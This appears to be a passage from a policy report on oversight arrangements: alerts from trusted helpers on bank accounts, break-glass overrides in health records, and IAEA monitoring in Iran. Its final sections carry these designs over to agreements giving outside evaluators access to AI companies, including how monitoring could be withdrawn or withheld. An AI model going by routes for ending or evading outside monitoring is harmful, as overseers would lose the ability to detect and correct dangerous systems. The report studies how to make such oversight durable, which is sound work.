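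The problem arises because the account holder is both the principal, who asked for the oversight, and the person being monitored. What she wants when she is well may conflict with what she wants when she is ill, and the software follows her most recent instruction.

Both of those users suggested locks. One thought that changes to the alerts could require the ally's approval, provided the ally understood the illness. The other wanted the user and ally to agree on the settings, perhaps for two weeks at first, and to need both their passwords to change them. She said the lock should apply only to the alerts and should never stop anyone from spending. Joint approval of the monitoring is much less intrusive than joint approval of every purchase. The trial did not test either idea.

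Delayed revocation is a gentler alternative. Several UK banks delay the removal of gambling blocks, which stop card payments to betting companies. A customer can switch the block on instantly, but switching it off typically takes two or three days to take effect.

The same rule could apply to alerts. Suppose a man agrees while well that his sister will keep receiving alerts for 72 hours after he cancels them. If he cancels at 2 a.m. on a Friday, she immediately gets a message saying so and has until Monday to see what he is spending and talk to him. The message may help her more than the three extra days of alerts, because a sudden cancellation at that hour is a warning sign. OBIE's proposal would have banks and apps notify each other when a customer cancels, and a helper could get the same notice.

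A 72-hour delay would be too short for an episode that lasts for weeks, and it might even end before the alerts reach him. Toucan could check accounts only four times a day, and most payments took two or three days to clear, so a purchase on Friday might not trigger an alert until Monday. The same delay would be much more useful if the bank sent its own alerts when the customer paid.

### When the helper is the danger

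A delay that protects someone from her own decisions can also leave her stuck with a helper who is stealing from her. Alpin reports that more than one person gave a "friend" money to pay bills and was left without enough to live on when the friend disappeared with it. Lees quotes someone who thought they were getting help but was coerced into handing over thousands of pounds.

| When cancellation takes effect | Customer cancels in a crisis | Customer cancels because the helper is abusing access |
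|---|---|---|
| At once | The helper loses sight of the account | The abuse stops |
| After 72 hours | The helper has time to respond | The abuse can continue for three days |
| Only when the helper agrees | The helper can keep watching | The helper can refuse |
| At once, if a neutral third person agrees | Depends on whether that person recognises the crisis | Depends on whether that person believes the customer |

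No single rule works in both cases, but different parts of the permission can have different rules. The power to spend should end as soon as the customer cancels, since a trusted person can notice that she is unwell without having her card for three more days. Alerts can continue for a while after she cancels because they can't be used to move money.

Limits also reduce how much a customer can lose when cancellation is slow. If a helper's card has a limit of £100 a week and the bank takes 72 hours to cancel it, a dishonest helper can take at most £100, or £200 if the limit resets in that time. A helper with the customer's own login could empty the account. People who want an arrangement that is hard to cancel should therefore be especially careful to keep it narrow.

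Sharing information can also put the customer at risk, because a controlling partner who receives alerts with the names of shops could find out that the customer is paying for a hotel room or a solicitor. An alert in Toucan's style, which only prompts the recipient to get in touch, reveals far less, though it might still lead to unwelcome phone calls. In such cases the customer needs a way to cancel access immediately, perhaps through trained bank staff or a second person named in advance. The bank could record each cancellation and review it later.

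The Office of the Public Guardian is a safeguard of this kind for powers of attorney. It can investigate suspected abuse, but somebody has to notice and report it first, and Lees points out that people who are unwell can find formal complaints very hard to pursue.

### Deciding in advance

A delay has some legitimacy if the customer chose its terms herself while she was well, but the bank may not be able to hold her to it. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act lets people make unwise decisions as long as they have the capacity to decide, and someone can be quite ill without losing that capacity in law. She can also revoke a lasting power of attorney while she still has capacity. But the FCA's rules require firms to avoid foreseeable harm, and banks told the charity that they struggle to satisfy both the Act and the rules.

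Customers feel the same tension. Among those in the 2025 survey who had given someone access or considered it, 37% thought they should always be free to spend as they liked, even unwisely. But 68% wanted the bank to protect them from financial harm if it had concerns about their ability to make a decision, so some must have agreed with both statements.

People with severe mental illness can use an Advance Choice Document to record their wishes about treatment while they are well. The charity wants these documents to cover money too, and the government has agreed to address this in a new code of practice. Lees recommends recording whether the person has a trusted helper and whether they have any arrangement with the bank. Hospital staff would then know whom to call, but the document would not by itself give the helper access to the account or stop the patient from cancelling that access.

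An advance arrangement also needs a way to decide when the crisis has begun. Two-thirds of respondents agreed that a person they had nominated should be able to access their banking if that person had significant concerns about their wellbeing. Many respondents would not accept a helper they hadn't chosen. Only 40% would extend this access to anyone who could prove they were next of kin or a carer, and 32% were against it.

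Respondents disagreed about how often the bank should check that they still want the helper to have permission. Of the 77 who answered, 30% wanted it to ask every time the helper needs access, 16% monthly, 21% once a year and 13% never. A uniform 90-day rule like the one for apps would suit few of them. Asking every time was the most popular choice, but it is also the hardest to combine with an advance commitment, because it gives the customer a new chance to refuse in the middle of the crisis.

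## Health records: patients' choices and the emergency override

Some health record systems let patients choose which clinicians see which parts of their record, but let clinicians override that choice in an emergency. They allow the override because a patient may be unconscious when a doctor needs a part she has hidden, whereas a bank customer can usually still answer the phone in a crisis.

Hospitals often call the override "break-glass" access. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, a July 2026 proposal for a health card that patients carry, gives its usual conditions: the clinician must state a reason, the system logs the access automatically, and somebody reviews it afterwards. Suppose a patient has hidden her mental health history from everyone except her family doctor. An ambulance brings her to hospital, confused and with an irregular heartbeat. The emergency doctor uses the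 override, types "confused, can't say what she takes", and finds an antidepressant that disturbs the heart's rhythm in overdose. A week later a privacy officer reads the entry and checks that the doctor was treating her that day, because the override alone wouldn't stop someone with a login from opening her record without a good reason.

### What patients chose in Indiana

Schwartz, Caine and colleagues (2015), in *Patient Preferences in Controlling Access to Their Electronic Health Records*, report what they describe as the first study in which patients' choices changed what their clinicians could see. The researchers approached 139 patients at a primary care clinic in Indiana, and 105 took part. A form asked each patient three questions:

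- Whose access did they want to restrict? They could pick doctors, nurses or other staff, as a group or by name.
- Which information did they want to restrict? They could pick everything, or any of five sensitive categories: sexually transmitted infections, HIV or AIDS, sexual health and pregnancy, drug or alcohol use, and mental health.
- Which ages should the restriction cover?

Anything a patient didn't restrict stayed open, which is the reverse of a fail-safe default. In *Designing a System for Patients Controlling Providers' Access*, Leventhal, Cummins and colleagues explain that patients in earlier focus groups had expected their clinicians to see everything.

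| Choice | Patients |
|---|---|
| Restricted nobody | 60 |
| Hid the whole record from some of the clinic's staff | 31 |
| Hid the whole record from everyone on the list | 5 |
| Hid only part of the record from at least one person | 9 |

Of the 105 patients, 45 (43%) restricted somebody's access, but only nine hid particular kinds of information or particular years. All but one of the 105 had information in a sensitive category. Nobody used the HIV category to hide information, although half of the records contained an HIV test or related data.

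Thirty-one of the patients gave some people more access than others. Six hid their whole record from the "other staff" but left it open to every doctor and nurse. They seem to have cared more about who was looking than about what that person would find. Leventhal and colleagues cite earlier research that fits this. Among patients with sensitive information, 90% would give their primary care doctor full access, but only 55% would give it to specialists, 40% to nurses and 15% to researchers. Health Data Management's *Why patients are picky about what health data they’re willing to share* describes a survey of 1,246 patients about medical research, in which willingness to share also varied with the researchers' affiliation.

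The form may have encouraged patients to hide everything rather than choose categories, because hiding everything took a single tick. Someone who was worried about one diagnosis but unsure which category it belonged to could use that option. Users of the Toucan banking app did choose between kinds of information, but they had only three alerts to consider.

Patients also make little use of tools for correcting their own records. *Patients Managing Their Medical Data in Personal Electronic Health Records*, a 2022 review, found that between 0.2% and 22% of registered users changed their core medical data when no study task required it. This is weak evidence about sharing, because a patient whose record is accurate has no reason to edit it.

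### Choosing without knowing the consequences

A patient can tick a box without understanding what ticking it will do. After making their choices, 96% of the Indiana patients agreed that they understood what information their record contained. Nobody tested whether they did, and there are reasons to doubt it.

Sixteen patients hid their whole record from every participating doctor. In an earlier study, which included many patients from the same health system, every patient would have shared their less sensitive information with their primary care doctor. Schwartz and colleagues wonder whether some patients thought they were granting access when they were blocking it, and whether patients knew that nurses open the record to renew prescriptions. The consent process included a statement that hiding information could affect care, but the medical student who guided patients through the form discussed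 this only if patients asked, and few did.

The researchers also didn't tell patients about one limit of the software, which they thought would be too difficult to explain. The software could hide diagnoses, test results and drugs that the system stored as separate items, but it couldn't remove mentions of them from clinicians' written notes. Leventhal and colleagues illustrate this with a fictitious patient who has hidden her mental health data. A search for alprazolam, an anti-anxiety drug, no longer brings up her three pharmacy records, but it still brings up two discharge summaries and a visit note that mention the drug.

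Afterwards, 96% of patients agreed that the process made them feel only the right people had access. That confidence could easily have been misplaced for anyone who had hidden a single category of their record. Hiding the whole record protected patients better than hiding one category, because it left the clinician's screen empty.

*Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), Rostad's doctoral thesis, found a similar difficulty in a usability study of records that patients control themselves, where the main challenge was keeping patients informed about the consequences of sharing. Leventhal and colleagues suggest asking each patient what they consider sensitive, then having a program, with a clinician's help, turn the answer into a list of specific items. A preview of the nurse's screen would also be useful, because a patient who saw the drug's name still in a visit note would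 know that the restriction hadn't fully worked.

### How clinicians used the override

Clinicians at the Indiana clinic knew that some patients might have hidden information, but not which patients or what information. The researchers worried that a notice such as "HIV results withheld" would reveal what the patient had hidden. For the same reason, they hid negative test results along with positive ones and put the break-glass button on every patient's record, including patients outside the trial.

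Tierney, Alpert and colleagues (2015), in *Provider Responses to Patients Controlling Access to their Electronic Health Records*, counted 102 uses of the override button in six months. Ninety-two were on patients who weren't in the trial and so had no restrictions to override. The other ten involved six of the 43 returning patients with hidden data (14%). Clinicians never used the button on the 49 returning patients who had hidden nothing. Perhaps an oddly empty record made some clinicians suspicious.

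The log can't confirm this, because it recorded the date, time, patient, clinician and next screen, but not the reason for the override. A reviewer could have found out who looked at whose record but would have had to ask why. Clinicians may have used the override rarely because they had little need for the hidden information or didn't know it existed, so the low number of overrides doesn't show that fear of review restrained anyone.

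Tierney and colleagues report that 54% of the providers thought patients should control who sees their record, but 58% thought restrictions could harm their relationships with patients and 71% thought the quality of care would suffer. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Should Patients Be Able to Limit Doctor Access to Medical Records* (2015), about half felt comfortable with the restrictions and a quarter strongly did not. Healthcare Innovation's *Real World Trial of Impact of Patient Controlled Access to EMRs* adds that some objected because they didn't want to be responsible for unsafe care.

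These figures come from at most 31 people and describe what they expected, so they don't show that anyone received worse care. The objection about responsibility is still a good one, because a doctor can't decide to override a restriction she doesn't know about. The software could check each new prescription against the drugs the patient has hidden and warn the doctor only if they clash.

### Do emergencies justify an override?

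The argument for an override has three premises: nobody can foresee every emergency, refusing access in an emergency does more harm than exposing the record, and later review deters abuse.

Rostad's thesis argues that care is too unpredictable for strict access rules, and a large hospital in Buenos Aires found this even in routine work. *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record* (Alassia, Benítez and colleagues, 2015) describes how the hospital studied its staff's needs, wrote rules about who ordinarily needs which records, and asked staff to justify any access the rules didn't cover. Their answers showed that the rules had overlooked nutritionists, referrals and billing. Designers who miss routine needs like these will also fail to predict some emergencies.

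Researchers have barely measured whether patients are harmed more by withholding their records or by having them exposed. *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records*, a 2017 systematic review of shared records in unscheduled care, found no study that measured their effect on the quality or safety of care. Its best figure comes from Scottish clinicians' own reports that seeing the record changed what they did in 20% of cases. Even that share matters when patients can't speak for themselves.

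Exposure can do harm too. A hospital can't make a colleague forget what he has read, and a patient who expects exposure may tell her next doctor nothing. The comparison still seems to favour access when the patient is unconscious, but much less convincingly at an ordinary appointment, where the clinician can ask for permission and explain why it matters. The need for access in emergencies therefore doesn't justify an override as broad as the one in the Indiana trial, which clinicians could use whenever they thought it important, in a clinic that mostly saw people well enough to answer questions.

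### Too many overrides to review

Review can deter abuse only if reviewers can keep up with the volume of access. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined logs from a Norwegian hospital system that gave staff exceptional access to records beyond their normal permissions. In one month, staff used this access more than 295,000 times and opened the records of about 54% of 99,352 patients. Of the system's 12,258 users, 43% used it, averaging about 56 times each. Rostad and Edsberg concluded that it was too common to count as exceptional. The log was too large to audit, and the reasons staff gave were uninformative.

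These staff were bypassing the hospital's rules about who needed which record, rather than restrictions that patients had chosen. Most of them were probably doing their jobs under rules that didn't fit the work. Their overrides make review harder, because a reviewer looking for someone snooping on a neighbour has to get through thousands of legitimate entries.

In Buenos Aires, staff opened records 20.5 million times in a year, and about 15% of those accesses required a justification. Staff typed over a million reasons in their own words, and 52% of these reasons were nonsense or unclear abbreviations. They used this free-text option less as the year went on. Alassia and colleagues suspect that many switched to "patient under my care", which took only two clicks. The system didn't check whether this was true. Requiring a reason achieves little if people can just pick the quickest answer.

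The workload is easy to estimate. Assume that reviewing one access takes five minutes and that a full-time reviewer has 150 hours a month:

reviewers needed = accesses per month × 5 / (60 × 150)

| | Indiana clinic | Norwegian hospital system | Buenos Aires hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accesses to review per month | 17 | 295,000 | 257,000 |
| Full-time reviewers needed | 0.01 | 164 | 143 |

In Indiana, one person could review everything in under 90 minutes a month, but a single reviewer in Norway could check only 1,800 accesses a month, or 0.6% of the total. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian student report, similarly found by simulation that a complete audit was unfeasible at a large hospital and that checking even a few percent of the entries was a very large job.

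If the reviewer picks accesses at random and checks a share p of them, someone who makes n improper accesses has this chance of having at least one reviewed:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.6%, a nurse who looks up an ex-husband once faces a 0.6% chance of review. Ten improper accesses bring the chance to about 6%, and a hundred to about 46%. Those figures also assume that the reviewer always recognises abuse. If she recognises it only half the time, the chance of getting caught after ten improper accesses falls to about 3%. Reviews at this rate might eventually catch a habitual snoop, but they will hardly deter someone who wants to look once.

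### Getting the number down

The best remedy is to fix the ordinary rules so that staff seldom need an override. *Experience-based access management* proposes using access logs to find where the permissions a system enforces differ from those that professional and legal standards would support. The Buenos Aires hospital did a simple version of this when it decided to add overlooked needs to its rules. It also planned to restrict other access more tightly and keep a separate button for emergencies.

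A hospital could cheat by letting everyone see every record, which would eliminate overrides. The number of overrides therefore means little unless the hospital also reports how many people can open a record without one.

Staff are also likely to use an override routinely if it is faster than the normal procedure. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a 2025 review of electronic medicine cabinets, describes staff who routinely used the override to take drugs before a pharmacist had checked the order, even when nothing was urgent. Queues at the cabinet contributed, and one suggested remedy was for doctors to write their prescriptions on time.

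Hospitals can also focus on the accesses that most need attention. *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013) describes sending an immediate alert to a responsible person, who can then investigate. This suits a system with a few overrides a day, but the Norwegian system would have produced nearly 10,000 alerts a day. Software could narrow these to cases where, for example, the patient has no appointment with the clinician's department or shares the clinician's surname.

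Patients could do some of the reviewing themselves. The Norwegian overrides come to about five or six a month for each patient affected, few enough to read, and a patient would spot a neighbour's name much faster than a privacy officer would. Legitimate names might also alarm patients, because, as Leventhal and colleagues point out, most patients at the Indiana clinic knew their own doctor and nurses but not the other staff who might treat them. A useful notice would have to include the staff member's job and a better reason for the access than the ones staff typed in Buenos Aires.

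## Nuclear monitoring in Iran: what remains when access is withdrawn

For more than a year, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, made recordings in Iran that the government didn't let it watch. Iran kept the recordings and said it would release them only if its 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers came back into force. The deal never did, and the IAEA says it can no longer recover some of the information it would have had.

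### How inspectors watch a site while they are away

According to the IAEA's *Bulletin*, the agency regularly sends about 275 inspectors into the field, and its safeguards (its system of checks) cover more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. Inspectors can't be at every site all the time, so the agency tries to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that lets them vouch for what happened between visits.

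The record begins with accounts. Under the rules in the IAEA's safeguards glossary, governments report changes in their stocks of nuclear material, and plants periodically count everything they hold. The agency can then calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If a plant starts with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg, ships 180 kg and has 517 kg at the next count, 3 kg is unaccounted for. The difference may just be measurement error. If the standard deviation of the calculation is 2 kg, a 3 kg difference is unremarkable. If it is 0.5 kg, the difference is six standard deviations and someone has to explain it. The less precise the measurements are, the more a thief can take before the loss is too large to pass for error.

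The accounts may also be false, so inspectors measure a random sample of containers. The glossary gives a formula for the size of the sample:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

Here N is the number of containers, β is the acceptable chance of missing a theft, and D is the number of containers a thief would have to empty to get the amount that worries the agency. If there are 100 containers, a thief would have to empty five of them, and the acceptable chance of missing the theft is 5%, the inspectors must measure 46 containers.

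Seals save much of that work. An IAEA seal shows whether someone has opened a container since the inspectors closed it, though it doesn't keep anyone out. Simple seals have unique markings that an inspector checks later, and others have a battery-powered circuit that logs every opening. Inspectors also examine the container itself, since someone could cut through the back and leave the seal intact. Cameras and radiation detectors record activity in the building.

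Where material is hard to measure again, the agency normally monitors it in two ways at once. Suppose a store of used reactor fuel has both a seal and a camera. If the camera fails for a week, the intact seal still shows that nobody opened the store. If an electrician breaks the seal in an emergency, the footage shows what he did. If each device fails in one month out of a hundred, and the failures are unrelated, both fail together in one month out of ten thousand. But a government can shut out the inspectors and stop both devices on the same day, and a third device wouldn't prevent that.

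A broken seal or a blank recording doesn't prove theft, so inspectors measure the material again to determine whether any is missing. They can do this only while they can reach it.

Some instruments also send their data outside the country, often to the agency's headquarters in Vienna, and keep a local recording only as a backup. The agency then learns quickly when an instrument stops working and already has the data up to that point.

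### Managed access

Seals and cameras cover places that the agency knows about. To look for undeclared nuclear work elsewhere, it relies on the Additional Protocol, which many countries have signed on top of their basic safeguards agreement. Inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' written notice of a visit under the Protocol and state their reasons. For a place on a site they are already inspecting, two hours' notice can be enough.

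A country may have legitimate secrets at such a place. Under managed access, it lets the inspectors in but arranges the visit to protect commercial secrets, physical security, or information that would help someone build a weapon. The arrangements must still let the inspectors obtain "credible assurance of the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities".

Suppose inspectors want to know whether a factory that makes missile parts also enriches uranium. The government could put a cloth over a secret machine and keep one room closed, as long as the inspectors could answer their question another way, perhaps by wiping surfaces near the closed door and testing the dust for uranium. In certain cases, a country that can't provide the required access at all must make every reasonable effort, without delay, to satisfy the agency by other means or at a neighbouring location. An online platform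 that objects to a request under the EU's Digital Services Act must similarly propose an alternative.

### Iran reduces access

Iran has two sets of obligations. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds it to a basic safeguards agreement, in force since 1974. The 2015 deal added much closer monitoring, including the Additional Protocol, in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to abandon its commitments under it in 2019.

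In early 2021 Iran announced that it would stop the additional monitoring on 23 February, under a law its parliament had passed to press for an end to sanctions. According to the February issue of the IAEA's quarterly report, *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), inspectors would lose their access under the Additional Protocol and under the special arrangements for monitoring enrichment, uranium ore concentrate and the manufacture of parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Iran also stopped applying a rule on early notice of new nuclear facilities, although the agency insisted that the rule was legally binding and Iran couldn't change it alone.

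Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, warned that the agency might not be able to recover the knowledge it would need to resume its work later. On 21 February he reached a "temporary bilateral technical understanding" with Iran for up to three months. The agency's equipment would keep recording, and Iran would store the data under IAEA seal.

Three months might have been enough time to revive the nuclear deal. Davenport (2021), writing for the Arms Control Association, noted that Iran and the new Biden administration were both signalling interest in returning to it but hadn't agreed on the steps.

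### The understanding lapses

The three months ended on 24 May without a deal, and the two sides agreed to continue for one more month. Four days later, Iran wrote that it had decided not to extend the understanding but would keep the recordings for up to a month instead of erasing them. After 24 June it gave no official answer. In its September 2021 report, the IAEA said it had only informal indications that the equipment was still running.

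Equipment that doesn't regularly transmit data to Vienna needs servicing at least every three months. By the agency's count, the three months ran out around 24 August, while Iran wasn't responding.

The agency had also lost evidence at Karaj, where a workshop made centrifuge parts. After an incident there on 23 June, Iran removed the four IAEA cameras, and inspectors didn't see them until 4 September. One camera was severely damaged and another was destroyed. The inspectors recovered storage media from three cameras, but the fourth camera's storage medium and recording unit were missing.

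Iran later allowed servicing again, and in December it let the IAEA install new cameras at Karaj. In a June 2022 report, the agency said it couldn't rule out that the workshop had produced something before those cameras went in. Because of the gap in the data, it could no longer recover full continuity of knowledge about the production of two centrifuge parts, rotor tubes and bellows. It still thought the surviving recordings could show whether Iran's later declarations were consistent with the agency's other information.

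### The cameras come down

On 8 June 2022 Iran announced that it would remove the remaining monitoring equipment installed under the 2015 deal. The Arms Control Association described this as retaliation for a censure by the IAEA's board. The equipment included 27 cameras, an instrument that measured enrichment at Natanz and a flow meter at a heavy-water plant. About 40 other cameras stayed because the basic safeguards agreement covered them, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*.

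The existing recordings remained in Iran under seal. Grossi said that if inspectors could put the cameras back within three to four weeks, they might still be able to check Iran's declarations against the data. A longer interruption would require much stricter inspections, presumably because a workshop could make many more parts in a year than in three weeks.

Iran missed the deadline by months. In May 2023 the agency reinstalled cameras at workshops in Esfahan (IAEA, 2023), but by then nobody outside Iran had watched centrifuge production there for nearly eleven months. Even then, the agency was still describing how it would check the older recordings if Iran returned to the deal.

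### A back-up that depended on Iran

While it lasted, the 2021 understanding kept the cameras running but didn't let the IAEA see what they recorded. It preserved evidence for later, but the agency couldn't use it to detect a violation in progress, and each condition for using the evidence depended on Iran.

| What the back-up needed | Who controlled it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Regular servicing | IAEA technicians, with Iran's permission | Iran let the three-month limit pass in August 2021, then allowed servicing again |
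| Recordings that survived | Iran, which held them | One camera's storage went missing at Karaj |
| No long interruption | Iran | Iran had the cameras removed in June 2022 |
| Release of the data | Iran, once the parties had restored the deal | The parties never restored it |

The seals protected the recordings against secret tampering, but a government can leave seals intact and still refuse to hand over the recordings.

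The chance that stored recordings will expose a violation is roughly:

chance = recorded × survives × released × recognised

Each term is the probability that a step succeeds if the earlier ones did. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the cameras recorded a violation, a 95% chance that the recording survives, and an 80% chance that an inspector who watches it recognises the violation. If Iran has to release the recording, the overall chance of detecting the violation is about 72%. If Iran can choose, and would release incriminating footage only one time in ten, the chance falls to about 7%, and better cameras would barely raise it.

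Iran's refusal to hand over the recordings was weak evidence that they showed anything wrong. A refusal would normally be suspicious, because innocent footage is easier to release than incriminating footage. But Arms Control Association's *IAEA Begins to Reinstall Cameras in Iran* explains that Iran had said in advance it would hand over the data when the deal returned. Iran could therefore use the recordings to bargain whatever they showed.

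Keeping the only copy of the monitoring data in Iran protected Iran's secrets if the arrangement broke down, but it didn't protect the inspectors' access to the data. The arrangement would have been stronger if an encrypted copy had gone to Vienna or a neutral country, with a rule that the custodian must release it if Iran ended the monitoring early. Iran might well have rejected that rule, because withholding the data was part of its pressure on the United States. Sealed logs that an AI company keeps only on its own servers would have the same weakness, since the company could withhold them from monitors.

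### Did the recordings help?

The best argument for the understanding is that without it there would probably have been no recordings. Iran's law set a deadline, and Grossi had about a week between Iran's formal notice and the date the monitoring was due to stop. If the parties had restored the deal that spring, the IAEA could have compared a few months of footage with Iran's declarations. The IAEA gave up little under the arrangement, and the diplomats got more time. World Nuclear News' *IAEA secures 'temporary understanding' with Iran* covered the outcome under the heading "A reasonable result".

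The argument against this arrangement is that the recordings made the loss of oversight look smaller than it was. The joint statement published by the IAEA said the agency would "continue" its necessary verification and monitoring. A reader could easily have concluded that inspectors were still watching. CBS News reported in May 2021 that the restrictions went much further than the two sides had first acknowledged. They covered data from enrichment monitors, electronic seals and measuring devices as well as cameras.

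The recordings that Iran was holding probably also missed some centrifuge testing. The Institute for Science and International Security (2021), a think tank that studies nuclear programmes, noted that Iran had begun testing centrifuges in a Natanz workshop that the 2015 deal didn't list.

By September 2021 the IAEA was acknowledging the loss, telling its board that its confidence had declined significantly and that the problem was serious. But the first description had been too reassuring, and the arrangement lost value each time Iran extended it without releasing any recordings. By September 2022 about a year and a half of recordings were waiting to be reviewed, according to an analysis in The Cipher Brief (2022).

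On balance, the understanding seems to have been worthwhile in its first few months, when a return to the deal was a real possibility. It would have misled fewer people if the agency had said in every announcement which equipment was recording and which data its inspectors had seen.

### The attacks of 2025 and the end of ordinary inspections

Throughout these disputes, inspectors kept visiting Iran's declared enrichment plants under the basic safeguards agreement. They were at the underground plant at Fordow on 10 June 2025 and at the Natanz pilot plant the next day.

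On 13 June 2025 Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States later joined the attacks. The IAEA stopped its inspections at once, with Iran's agreement, and by the end of the month it had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September the IAEA reported that since the attacks began it had received no reports from Iran accounting for its nuclear material and had entered no facility except the Bushehr power plant. It was relying on commercial satellite images and public sources, which can reveal damage to a building but not how much uranium is underneath it.

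This was a much greater loss than in 2021, when Iran withdrew the additional monitoring but left the basic inspections in place. At that time the agency could still measure the uranium at declared plants, but now it had lost track of the uranium as well.

Iran also had no legal right to suspend the basic agreement "under any circumstances", according to the agency's June 2026 report (The Korea Times, 2026). The inspectors' rights under this agreement are far stronger than METR's at Anthropic, but they still need Iran to let them in.

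A new war began on 28 February 2026, with more strikes on nuclear sites. Inspectors visited Bushehr in September. That month the IAEA's board also referred Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to meet its obligations. In a report on 13 November, Grossi proposed "incremental steps" towards the inspectors' return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Two days later Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, said inspectors wouldn't see the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026).

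The agency counts a refusal of access as a possible anomaly, which calls for investigation but doesn't prove that anyone has diverted material. In its November report, the agency said it could not conclude that no material had been diverted, but it did not say that any had been. It also acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation. A government whose nuclear sites have just been bombed has reasons to keep outsiders away that a government in peacetime doesn't, but it still has a duty to account for the uranium.

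### Which gaps can inspectors repair?

In its 2025 report, the IAEA says its loss of knowledge about nuclear material "urgently needs to be addressed", but that it "will not be able to restore" its knowledge of the production and current stocks of centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate.

The agency has a fairly good starting figure for the uranium. It estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%. Weapons usually need about 90%, and the 2015 deal allowed no more than 3.67%. If inspectors return, they can measure what Iran shows them and compare it with these figures, much as they would after finding a broken seal.

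The agency has no such figure for centrifuge parts made without its monitoring. Inspectors can count the machines Iran declares, but they don't know how many there should be. They can compare purchase records with production records, but a workshop that made undeclared parts might have left them out of both. The Cipher Brief's analysis quotes the agency's September 2022 warning that "considerable challenges would remain" even if Iran provided every record and the recovered data proved accurate.

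| Gap | What inspectors could do later | What might stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A broken seal on a uranium container | Measure the contents again | Who opened it |
| Enriched uranium unseen since June 2025 | Measure what Iran presents and compare it with the earlier estimate | What happened to any that is missing |
| The missing recording from Karaj | Compare Iran's records with the three other cameras' data, if readable | What only the fourth camera saw |
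| Centrifuge parts made without monitoring | Count the declared machines and check the records | Whether Iran made others |

Even the uranium may be hard to account for. If inspectors found 430 kg of the 440.9 kg of most enriched material, the remaining 10.9 kg could be under rubble, scattered by an explosion or hidden elsewhere. Iran may also have processed some of the material since the last measurement. In early 2026 the agency could give no information on the stockpile's "current size, composition or whereabouts", according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*.

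A small discrepancy in the uranium count matters more because the agency isn't sure it knows about all of Iran's centrifuges, and it can't repair that gap. It therefore can't rule out a hidden plant that could enrich the missing uranium further.

Inspectors also have no baseline for one known plant. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the agency that it intended to set up a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the attacks began that morning. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contained any nuclear material. A first visit could therefore establish what is there now but not what was there before.

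## An access agreement for AI evaluators built from these designs

An AI company and its evaluator could borrow terms from all of these arrangements, but they would have to change who can stop the monitoring. A bank customer who cancels her sister's alerts mostly risks her own money, and a patient who hides her drug history mostly risks her own health. They share information for their own benefit, so it makes sense to let them stop. But if an AI company ends its evaluator's access and then loses control of a model, much of the harm may fall on others who had no say in the decision, just as Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests.

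Even in banking and medicine, the customer's or patient's consent stops being decisive roughly where danger to other people begins. A customer can disconnect a budgeting app, but she can't stop her bank from looking for signs of money laundering. In many countries, doctors must report certain infectious diseases to the health authorities whether or not the patient agrees.

### May the company choose how outsiders watch it?

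This suggests a rule that a company may choose the form of access but may not refuse outside monitoring altogether. The rule is attractive but needs some limits.

A company could choose a form of access that reveals nothing, such as a weekly slide presentation, so it should have to show that evaluators can still answer their questions. A country must do the same when it covers a secret machine before a nuclear inspection. The rule also shouldn't apply to everything a company does. Training a small model to sort invoices endangers few outsiders, and monitoring it would waste the time of scarce evaluators.

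Security also complicates the rule. A leak can hurt the public as well as the company, so the company sometimes has a good public reason to remove a particular evaluator at once. That justifies replacing the evaluator but not continuing without one.

With those limits the rule seems right, at least for activities that could seriously harm outsiders. The designs would carry over roughly as follows:

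| Design | What an AI agreement can copy | What it has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions for banking apps | Narrow scopes, expiry dates, and logins that stop working soon after cancellation | The company can't end all monitoring just by withdrawing consent |
| Delayed cancellation of a trusted person's alerts | Somebody keeps watching after the cancellation | A different evaluator takes over, in case the first one caused the leak |
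| Emergency override for health records | A logged way past a restriction | A neutral person reviews every use, so uses must be rare |
| Iran's sealed recordings | Recording continues during a dispute | A copy goes outside the company, which can't block its release |
| Gujarat's assigned auditors | Someone else picks the monitor | That person chooses for competence instead of at random |

### Access that lasts too long

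Brundage and colleagues point out that companies usually share non-public information with evaluators under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Outsiders therefore can't easily compare how those contracts handle revocation. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from a taskforce at the British defence think tank RUSI, provides a more detailed public treatment. It draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, and was supported by Google.

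Hurel and colleagues rated how much each type of access contributes to each type of security risk. They rated the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous overall. Sending prompts and reading test results were among the least dangerous, though no type of access was free of risk. The ratings are expert judgements, and they acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical.

Theft of an evaluator's login and access persistence make all the other risks worse. Access persistence means that someone exploits an account that still works after the evaluation has ended. Hurel and colleagues recommend logins that expire automatically, a checklist for closing accounts, searches for dormant accounts, and a contractual duty to report breaches. They consider access to computing infrastructure the hardest kind to detect and revoke.

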